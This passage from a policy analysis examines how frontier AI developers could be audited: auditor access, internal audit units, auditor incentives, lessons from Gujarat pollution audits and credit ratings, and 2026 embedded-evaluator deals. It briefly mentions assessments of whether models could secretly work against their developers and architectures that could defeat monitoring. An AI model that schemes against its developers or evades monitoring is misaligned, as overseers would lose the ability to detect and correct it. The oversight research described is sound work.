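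Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may interact with auditors. Such rules could list approved channels and protect anyone who uses them from discipline. Auditors should also choose whom to interview, speak to them without a manager present, and check important statements against records. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, announced in November, instead lets OpenAI select the staff Apollo's assessors can speak to, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. An auditor working under such terms should tell readers who chose the interviewees.

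### Deep access and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. A description of a new training method could be very valuable to a competitor, and a list of weaknesses in a safeguard would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research from at least two frontier AI companies. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

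But some of the most valuable secrets are also important evidence about safety. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" but excluded certain categories, including model architectures (the basic designs of models), which it considered especially likely to leak. The dismissed OpenAI researchers had warned that some new architectures could make a model's reasoning much harder for people to follow. An auditor who cannot ask about a model's architecture may not learn why monitoring has stopped working.

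Working at the company's offices is a partial solution. The auditor can read sensitive records on a monitored computer and leave without copies, as advisers sometimes do during merger negotiations. The company can also restrict its most sensitive material to one or two vetted auditors who sign confidentiality agreements. These measures make theft harder, but people can still remember what they read. If each auditor sees only part of the evidence, the team may also miss how the parts fit together.

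The law can help by requiring companies to give auditors access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and can almost dictate the terms. The Illinois General Assembly passed an Act with an access clause that gives auditors a legal basis for their requests. No clause can settle in advance which design documents an auditor will need to reach a given conclusion, so the state's guidance could list the records that every auditor must see and provide a quick way to resolve disputes about the rest.

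Auditors also need a rule for when a company still refuses access. Financial auditors qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when a company withholds important evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors should likewise draw an unfavourable inference if a developer refuses access without adequate justification. A developer with a genuine security concern could offer another way to check the same claim, such as letting the auditor watch staff run a test. If it offers no alternative, the auditor should report that the claim is unverified and name the evidence the developer withheld.

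## What internal auditors can and cannot do

External auditors often face short visits and limits on what they may read. These limits constrain internal auditors much less, but internal auditors are also less independent.

### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (2020), the profession's global association, known as the IIA, recommends dividing responsibility for risk into three "lines". At an AI developer, the division might look like this:

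- The first line is the teams that train and release models. They own the risks, so they must run the required tests and fix the problems they find.
- The second line is specialists in safety, security and compliance, who help those teams and challenge their decisions.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board.

The board needs internal audit as a separate source of information because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives to tell them what is happening. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that executives may tell directors what they want to hear. When a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, the head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust that account, for instance by warning that the method for measuring the risks is flawed.

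A safety team that runs evaluations isn't an internal auditor, however critical its members are. It usually designs the tests, helps decide which results are worrying and advises on the release, so an auditor would need to examine its work too. It also answers to executives, who can reorganise it. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had moved the work of its Preparedness team into other groups. That team had tested whether OpenAI's models could help with biological attacks or cyberattacks. The IIA's standards are meant to protect internal auditors from this kind of executive control by giving the board a say in hiring and dismissing the head of internal audit.

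Anthropic has a team whose explicit job is to show how the company's methods for aligning its models could fail. This work comes closer to auditing, but the team studies whether the methods work, while an internal auditor would also check whether managers received the results in time and followed the company's rules.

### Design choices

Schuett argued that developers' own evaluations could mislead them. Developers may never test for a particular danger, laboratory results may not predict what happens in use, and the people interpreting a bad result may want to release the model. An internal auditor could question the choice of tests and sit in on discussions of the results. But Schuett left open how a developer should set up an internal audit unit.

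*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the practical choices, and the table summarises its advice.

| Choice | Options | What Gomez and colleagues favour | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models; the systems around them, such as access controls; governance, such as who approves a release | All three, starting with the greatest risks | High cost |
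| Staffing | Employees, an outside firm, or both | An employee as head of audit, who brings in outside specialists | Confusion over who is responsible for what |
| Access | Policies, procedures, working records and interviews, technical data | Whatever the conclusion requires, with secure rooms and time limits for the most sensitive data | Risk of leaks |
| Reporting line | Executives or the board | The board | Depends on directors who act |
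| Frequency | Yearly, quarterly, one-off or continuous | Yearly for governance, more often for fast-changing risks, automated checks for some systems | Safety staff lose time to repeated audits |
| Degree of assurance | Limited or reasonable | Reasonable if the evidence allows it; otherwise limited, with the gaps explained | Reasonable assurance needs deeper access |

An audit of governance is the cheapest kind and stays accurate longest, but it can miss technical failures. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet had left known software flaws unpatched. An audit of a model examines the danger most directly, but new ways of attacking the model can soon make the audit's conclusions outdated. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend combining audits at different levels.

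The best staffing arrangement may change as a company grows. Monzo, a British bank, used an outside firm for all its internal audits in 2018 and had a largely in-house team by 2024. An AI developer could recruit auditors from its safety team, but they would need to wait before auditing their former colleagues. The IIA's standards presume that auditors are not objective about work they were responsible for in the past 12 months.

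It is hard to decide how often to audit because developers release major models about every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. An auditor who reviewed releases once a year would have about three to examine, some of them long out of date. A quick review of one urgent subject takes six to eight weeks but supports only limited assurance.

These recommendations rest on reasoning and on practice in other industries. Nobody has yet published a test of them at a frontier developer.

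### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer's framework requires 12 tests for dangerous capabilities on the final version of every major model, before a committee decides whether to release it. An internal audit of this rule could go as follows:

1. The head of internal audit proposes the subject because a missed test could let a dangerous model out, and the board approves it.
2. The auditor lists the year's major releases using records from the software that puts models into service. A list from the safety team might leave out a model that nobody had tested. There were five releases, so there should be 60 test results.
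3. The auditor compares the time of each result with the time of the committee's decision. The auditor also compares a digital fingerprint of the tested model with one of the released model, because the two will differ if anyone changed the file in between.
4. An outside specialist reviews how staff ran the tests, including how many attempts they gave the model at each task.
5. The auditor reads the committee's minutes and interviews its members, as well as staff who objected to a release.
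6. The auditor writes up the findings with a cause, a recommendation, a named manager responsible for the repair and a deadline.
7. After the repair, the auditor checks the next two releases before closing the matter.

Suppose 57 of the 60 test results arrived on time, and three tests for cyberattack capability finished a few days late, each on a different release. All three results were acceptable. The auditor should report first that the committee approved three of its five releases without complete results, even though a manager could truthfully report that 95% of tests were on time.

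The cause is a checklist that let staff mark a test as "complete" once it had started. The auditor recommends that the release software proceed only once it has all 12 results, which would probably achieve more than telling staff to be more careful.

Anthropic's 2024 review of how well it had followed the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows why it matters who judges such findings. The company's latest evaluations had finished three days late, and some lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic concluded that the risk was minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

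After missing the deadline, Anthropic itself decided that the delay was harmless and then relaxed the deadline. Both decisions may have been sensible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its mistakes. But an internal auditor could have given the board a separate opinion on each decision.

### Inside access and its price

Internal auditors can attend meetings while staff are still making a decision, and return a month later to check whether a fix worked. They can also see material that a company would not show outsiders. For example, Anthropic withheld model architectures from METR, but it could clear an employee to read about them without the information leaving the company.

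Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers and take them to the board. This is not one of their usual jobs, but it would help staff who are unsure what they may tell outsiders. It would work only if staff trusted the auditors to protect them from their managers.

That trust is hard to earn because the company controls the auditors' pay and careers. OpenAI advertised a senior internal audit job, *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, with a salary of $342,000 to $380,000 plus equity. A finding that delayed a profitable release could therefore reduce the value of the auditor's shares. Technology companies normally pay staff partly in equity, but a board could offer its auditors more cash instead.

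Pressure can also be informal. Mélanie Roussy, an accounting researcher, interviewed internal auditors in Quebec's public sector for a 2013 study and found that they largely saw themselves as helpers and protectors of the top manager. An auditor with this attitude might warn an executive about a problem and never tell the board. Schuett recognises that executives can capture internal auditors in this way and concludes that companies also need external auditors.

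Internal audit reports are also usually private. A regulator or customer may never learn about a serious finding, so the public benefits only if the company acts on it.

Boards do not always act, and they may not succeed when they do. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Some directors reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them. After protests from staff and others, Altman returned and several directors left the board. Schuett cautions that it is hard to know what an internal auditor would have changed. An auditor might have given the directors better evidence but could not have secured the support of staff and investors for them.

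### Evidence from finance

Researchers can study internal audit in finance because US listed companies have to disclose serious weaknesses in their financial controls. *The Role of the Internal Audit Function* (Lin, Pizzini and colleagues, 2011) compared these disclosures with the characteristics of internal audit at 214 companies. Companies disclosed fewer weaknesses if their internal auditors were better educated, built quality checks into their fieldwork and audited activities related to financial reporting.

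Companies with better internal auditors disclosed fewer weaknesses, possibly because the auditors prevented them. But well-run companies may have had both better auditors and better controls, and fewer disclosures could also mean that nobody had found the problems. Lin and colleagues found that companies disclosed more weaknesses when their internal and external auditors coordinated their work, which suggests that cooperation helped the auditors detect them. Because these findings are correlations, a company cannot use them to estimate how many failures it would avoid by hiring better auditors.

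Joseph Carcello and colleagues (2020) controlled for some differences between companies by comparing parts of a single large company that internal auditors had examined with parts they had not. Managers' estimates of risk fell more in the audited parts, but managers may feel safer after an audit even if little has changed.

Internal auditors seem to need both skill and independence to be effective. Lawrence Abbott and colleagues (2016) surveyed heads of internal audit at large US companies, compared their answers with the quality of the companies' financial reports, and found that internal auditors needed to be both competent and independent to improve the reports.

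AI developers will struggle to meet the first condition, because few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Their internal auditors will also often have only the company's own framework to check against, whereas internal auditors in finance can compare accounts with detailed rules. The evidence from finance supports setting up internal audit units, but because of these differences it does not show how much they would reduce catastrophic risk.

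### When external auditors can rely on internal ones

External auditors do not have to repeat everything internal auditors have done. In financial audits, the international standard ISA 610 lets them use internal auditors' work only if those auditors are competent, sufficiently objective, and work systematically, with checks on quality. ISAE 3000 has a similar test.

Even when the internal auditors qualify, the external auditor must read their reports, repeat some of their tests, and make all the significant judgements. The external auditor remains solely responsible for the conclusion, and must do more of the work directly when the risk of a serious error is greater or a question requires more judgement.

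In the invented audit above, an external auditor might recheck ten of the 57 timely results, chosen at random, and accept the rest if those ten were correct. The external auditor should recheck all three late tests, along with every test for biological weapons, because a mistake there could be disastrous. The external auditor should also decide whether three late tests amount to a "material deviation" under the Illinois Act.

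Schuett notes that the IIA's standards require the head of internal audit to coordinate with external auditors and consider relying on their work. This avoids duplication, but a control can go untested if each side assumes the other has checked it. A written list of who tested each control would reveal such gaps.

External auditors can also miss control weaknesses. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compared 344 US companies that disclosed weaknesses in their first reports on their financial controls with 56 that had to amend theirs. At those 56 companies, managers and external auditors had both initially missed a serious weakness.

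In 2007, Auditing Standard No. 5 let external auditors rely more on internal auditors. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* reports that in 2009, US regulators suspected external auditors were systematically missing weaknesses. The greater reliance on internal auditors may not have been the cause.

### What AI companies have in 2026

When Schuett argued for internal audit, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit unit. OpenAI and Anthropic are now hiring internal auditors, although most of the public information about this comes from job advertisements.

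Anthropic's job advertisements focus on financial reporting. *Head of IT SOX* covers the computer systems behind the company's accounts, and *Head of Business Controls* covers financial processes as the company prepares to sell shares to the public. A listed company needs these controls, but the board could not use them to judge whether a biological weapons test was any good.

OpenAI is building its unit "from the ground up" and plans a broader scope, including model governance and human oversight of AI. A second OpenAI advertisement, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, covers other parts of the business. Both jobs are listed under Finance. The technology auditor will support reporting to executives, regulators and the board, but the advertisement does not establish that the unit's head answers to the board.

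Neither company's main safety documents give internal audit a clear role. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises regular internal reviews without specifying who will conduct them. It also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were good.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and then share it with the board. The board must approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with the risk from other developers. The officer also approves releases, interprets the policy and receives reports of possible breaches. Staff can choose another recipient for these reports, and a director can receive complaints about the officer. The board gets quarterly updates on reported breaches. These protections are useful, but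 they depend on someone noticing and reporting a breach, whereas an internal auditor would actively check for breaches.

Anthropic's *Compliance Governance & Oversight Lead* describes a compliance group that tests controls. This is second-line work, so an internal auditor would need to check it.

OpenAI relies on legal and compliance reviews to ensure that staff follow its Frontier Governance Framework, and it assesses the framework at least once a year. The board of the OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees safety practices across the company. Internal auditors could report directly to this committee, giving it evidence that had not passed through the managers it oversees. Either company may already have a private arrangement like this.

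### Requiring internal audit by law

Banking regulators require banks to have an internal audit unit. The New York Stock Exchange requires one at every company it lists. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it. Anthropic plans to list on Nasdaq, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, so the exchange would not require it to have such a unit.

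The EU AI Act has no rule on internal audit, but the accompanying Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to make somebody responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate. The Code gives a head of internal audit as an example but doesn't require one.

The state laws on frontier AI do not require an internal audit unit either. But Illinois requires a developer's external auditor to assess its internal controls. The auditor could report that nobody independent of management checks those controls, or that internal auditors found a problem and the board ignored it.

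A legal requirement would guarantee that an internal audit unit exists, but a reluctant company could fill it with people who never challenge anyone. Schuett notes that laws in other industries often state the requirement as a general principle and leave the details to guidance, which regulators can revise more easily. An outside assessment gives companies more freedom to design their own checks, but the external auditor comes once a year and may miss a problem that a permanent unit would have caught.

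Illinois could get some of the benefit of a requirement without changing its law. The state's guidance could ask external auditors to report who checks the developer's safety controls, whether those people answer to the board, and how long their most serious findings have been open. A developer with nobody to name would then have a strong reason to appoint someone before the next audit.

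## Choosing and paying external auditors

A developer controls its internal auditors' pay and careers, which is one reason to have an external auditor as well. But under the Illinois Act the developer also chooses and pays its external auditor, so an auditor whose report embarrasses the developer may not get next year's contract.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious breach and is tempted to leave it out of the report. Reporting it would cost the auditor *F*, the future fees this developer would otherwise have paid. Leaving it out carries a probability *p* that someone discovers the false report, and the auditor would then lose *L* in penalties, lawsuits and other clients. Honesty pays if

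*p* × *L* > *F*

If an auditor can keep $2 million in future fees by filing a false report but would lose $10 million if caught, the chance of detection must exceed 20% (2 ÷ 10) for the expected loss to be greater than the fees. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is only $1 million.

The table shows how different reforms change this calculation, using invented figures.

| Reform | Fees at stake (*F*) | Loss if caught (*L*) | Chance of detection needed |
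|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $10 million | 20% |
| The state assigns auditors at random, so the developer cannot drop one over a bad report | $0.2 million | $10 million | 2% |
| Auditors earn a good fixed fee, so they lose more if the state bars them | $2 million | $16 million | 12.5% |
| A second body re-inspects some of the work | $2 million | $10 million | Still 20%, but the actual chance rises |

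A fixed fee also stops the developer from paying more for a favourable report. The fee must cover the cost of the work, or auditors will be tempted to skip some of it.

The fees at stake include everything the auditor's firm hopes to sell to the developer. If the firm expects another $8 million from consulting, *F* rises to $10 million, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 100% to make honest reporting more profitable. Re-inspection alone could not achieve that, so the loss from being caught would also have to rise.

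The inequality shows how much a system relies on auditors' integrity. It does not predict how often auditors lie, because many would report a breach even at a loss to themselves.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that these reforms work comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor had to visit in three seasons, measure pollution in the factory's air emissions and wastewater, and send the results to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their certification for false reporting.

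*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although taking and analysing the samples properly would usually have cost considerably more. Many auditors evidently reported some measurements they had not taken. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and did little more than formally review them.

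The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 factories into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
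- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-inspections. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-inspected a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare what the auditors reported with what the colleges found soon afterwards.

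| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings within the legal limit in audits, compared with re-inspections | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Audit readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-inspection readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors had reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but re-inspections showed that 59% did. Auditors seem to have preferred numbers just under the limit because these made a factory look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

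Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at factories in the new one. The improvement therefore wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the new system. Many of these auditors reported more truthfully as soon as the incentives changed, which is also evidence against the theory, proposed by the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues, that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial.

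About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average emissions had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the normal variation in the readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They also had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for serious violations.

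Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue the parts depend on one another. Re-inspection alone would be weak if factories could still choose auditors known to be lenient, and higher pay alone would leave auditors free to accept bribes. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped separately, but the evidence for that isn't experimental.

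### What carries over to a handful of developers

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. The Illinois law will cover only a few developers, and few organisations can audit them, so some parts of the experiment will be easier to copy than others.

A central fund would be easier to run because it would collect from only a few companies. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so auditing five developers would cost at least $5 million a year. A state could charge each developer a fee and pay the auditor itself.

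Random assignment would protect AI auditors less than it protected auditors in Gujarat, where an auditor who annoyed one factory could expect to be assigned to many others. If there are only five developers and four qualified auditors, each auditor will soon be assigned to the same developer again, and a developer can complain to the others about a strict auditor. The state may also have to match auditors to developers by expertise or exclude those with conflicts of interest, which would make the assignment less random.

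Re-inspection also deters less when each auditor signs only a few reports. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, each with a 20% chance of re-inspection, inspectors would have had an 89% chance of re-measuring at least one (1 − 0.8^10). If Illinois re-examined one audit report in five, an auditor with a single client would face only a 20% chance of re-examination. A second body should therefore re-examine part of every audit.

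The largest difference is that a second inspector can measure the dust in a chimney again, but a second expert may honestly disagree with the first about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The developer may also have changed or retired the model by the time the second expert arrives. A bonus for accuracy would therefore suit factual findings, such as whether a test took place before a release. If the state paid auditors for agreeing with a second expert on matters of judgement, the auditors would learn to predict that expert's opinion.

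### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling bonds backed by a bundle of mortgages needed a rating agency to grade them, because many investors bought only bonds with a high grade. The bank chose and paid the agency, so it could show the deal to several agencies and hire whichever offered the best grade.

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that the rating agency Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had also relied on poor models of house prices, so commercial pressure was only one possible cause.

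Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite try to isolate the effect of that pressure. John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams inside one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that handled new business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared how two agencies rated the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business to lose.

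Shopping for a rating can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 20% chance of mistakenly rating a bond too high, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one rates it too high is 49% (1 − 0.8^3). A bank that can publish only the highest of the three ratings therefore more than doubles its chance of getting one the bond doesn't deserve.

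In 2008, the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge upfront, so that their pay depended less on offering the rating a bank wanted. But banks still chose which agency to use. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating the mistakes of the credit rating system. To keep developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, Illinois could require them to disclose every auditor they approached and every draft conclusion they received.

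### The September pledges and Anthropic's first choice

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, work inside the company. Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Reuters it did not explain how the evaluations should work.

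In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers proposed that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it. They also proposed that evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings, and that each company should use several evaluators with different expertise.

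On 18 September, the day the letter came out, Anthropic announced that it had chosen Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic cited Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, and acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

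Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of Accenture's staff to use its Claude models. This looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter advises against. Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation fee if Faculty's findings damaged that relationship, though Faculty may still do good work.

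Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic gave the work's urgency as the reason and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing a role for METR, which would fund its own work.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published.

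| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
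| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The four do quite different jobs. Goodfire will help OpenAI's staff find and fix problems, which is closer to consulting than to auditing. Mowshowitz also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has an unusually large financial interest in staying on good terms with it.

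None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. The Illinois audit will have to examine this. OpenAI's arrangements are therefore evaluations that could give an auditor evidence, but they can't replace the audit.

The agreements also give assessors less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI can also approve or reject individual members of the assessor's team. This power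 lets a company keep out a strict assessor even after choosing the organisation.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly accused OpenAI of failing to provide the promised access. Meinke said the company had interpreted the whole assessment as covering part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

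The dispute shows that an assessor can criticise a company in public while still working there. But Apollo had to negotiate for access after the work had been announced, and OpenAI could decide how much to concede.

### Dependence without payment

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organization accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access for these assessments.

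An evaluator that takes no fees still needs the company to give it access, so *F* in the inequality stands for the value of future access. That access could be worth more than a fee to a research organisation whose reputation and funding depend on studying the newest models. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted being careful because they wanted companies to let them back in.

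METR disclosed an example of this dependence in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information (METR, 2026). OpenAI could therefore have suppressed material, though the note doesn't show that it did.

Security measures can make auditors more dependent on the companies they audit. Reuters reports that AI companies have discussed barring evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time, to prevent leaks. An evaluator with only one client can't easily afford to lose it. Such a rule should apply to individual staff, so that their organisation can still work with several developers.

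Money can also reach evaluators indirectly. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues more broadly that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum share donors and former staff with the AI industry. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

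These connections do not prove bias, and people who have worked at a developer know where to look for problems. But an evaluator that accepts no fees can still hesitate to offend a donor who owns shares in the company. Readers need to know who funds an evaluator and where its senior staff used to work.

The access clause in the Illinois Act reduces this kind of dependence, because auditors who are entitled to see test records do not need the developer's goodwill to see them. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

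### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests and result-based pay, as in Illinois | Auditors cannot profit directly from a clean report | The developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it |
| Pooled funds | The developer no longer pays its auditor directly | Someone must run the fund, and the developer may still choose |
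| Assignment by the state | The developer cannot shop for a lenient auditor | Officials must judge auditors' skills and resist favouritism |
| Rotation | Long relationships cannot become too comfortable | Each new auditor must learn how the company works |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors have less reason to please a future employer | Fewer experts are available |
| Public auditors | The auditor does not depend on the company for income | Governments must recruit scarce experts and protect them from political pressure |
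| Several auditors at once | One auditor can expose another's false or careless report | Higher fees, more work for staff and more people who know secrets |

The Illinois ban imposes little burden and is worth having, but it leaves *F* almost unchanged because ordinary audit fees remain legal. It would achieve more if it also covered consulting work. US accounting law already restricts the other services that a financial auditor can sell to a company it audits.

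A pooled fund needs compulsory contributions. If developers pay voluntarily, they can threaten to withdraw, which gives the fund's managers a reason to avoid offending them. Developers also should not choose their own auditors, because they could still reward leniency by directing the fund's money to lenient auditors.

The state could assign auditors instead of letting developers choose them. It could draw an auditor at random from those qualified for the work and let the developer object only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest. Illinois would need to change its law to do this, because the Act requires developers to retain their own auditors.

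The evidence for rotating audit firms is weaker. Gujarat already prohibited a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors there still filed false reports. They could earn a reputation for leniency at one factory and use it to win work from the next. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of audit firms when Congress was drafting the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, but the final law did not require it.

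Rotation could work better if combined with job security. If a developer must hire its auditor for a non-renewable three-year term and cannot end the contract over an unwelcome finding, the auditor has no further fees from that developer to protect. Developers could offer such contracts now, without a new law.

Cooling-off periods are meant to keep evaluators from softening a report in the hope of a well-paid job at the company. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit firm must wait a year before auditing a company whose chief executive or top finance officer previously worked on the company's audit for that firm. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's detailed standard for independence overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers.

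A long ban on anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude many of the people capable of auditing one. A rule about future jobs would exclude fewer of them. It could prohibit the lead auditors from discussing employment with the developer during the audit and from joining it for a year afterwards.

Using several auditors raises *p*, because an auditor who hides a problem must worry that another will report it. The benefit is smaller if they all want the same company to invite them back, and the company could still publicise only the most favourable conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter therefore asks companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with one another and with company staff.

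### Public or private auditors

Governments could also do some of the auditing themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?*, Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024) compared audit regimes in nine industries. They concluded that the case for using a public body rather than a private firm depends on how dangerous the activity is, how sensitive the information is and how expensive it is to verify a company's claims.

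All of these point towards public auditors for the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, particularly those that require access to a model's internal workings. Stein and colleagues thought private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security more efficiently, because such audits are well established elsewhere. Private firms could also run tests that need only a model's answers.

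Bak-Coleman sees the resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants as the model for embedded evaluation at AI companies. The inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry. The plants therefore help to pay for inspection but can't choose or dismiss their inspectors. AI companies have so far kept the power to choose their embedded evaluators.

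Public auditors have their own conflicts of interest. Governments buy AI systems and want their national companies to succeed, so a minister may not welcome a finding that delays an important model. An independent agency with a protected budget would reduce this pressure. It would also need enough staff, which Stein and colleagues estimated might mean hundreds of people in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU. Recruiting them could be difficult because a senior audit job at OpenAI pays far more than most government posts.

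A state the size of Illinois probably can't build such an agency alone. It could leave the most technical model tests to a national body, pay for them through a levy on developers, and assign private auditors to check governance and compliance. These auditors would still need the national body's test results, so the law would have to let the auditors and the national body share confidential evidence.

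## Licensing and inspecting the auditors

Auditors who do not know how to do the work will produce poor audits, even if a state assigns them at random and pays them from a common fund. To prevent this, most fields with compulsory audits rely on a profession that decides who may enter, agrees on methods, inspects members' work and expels those who fall short. AI auditing has no such profession yet, but Illinois has already created demand for one.

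### Who could audit a frontier developer

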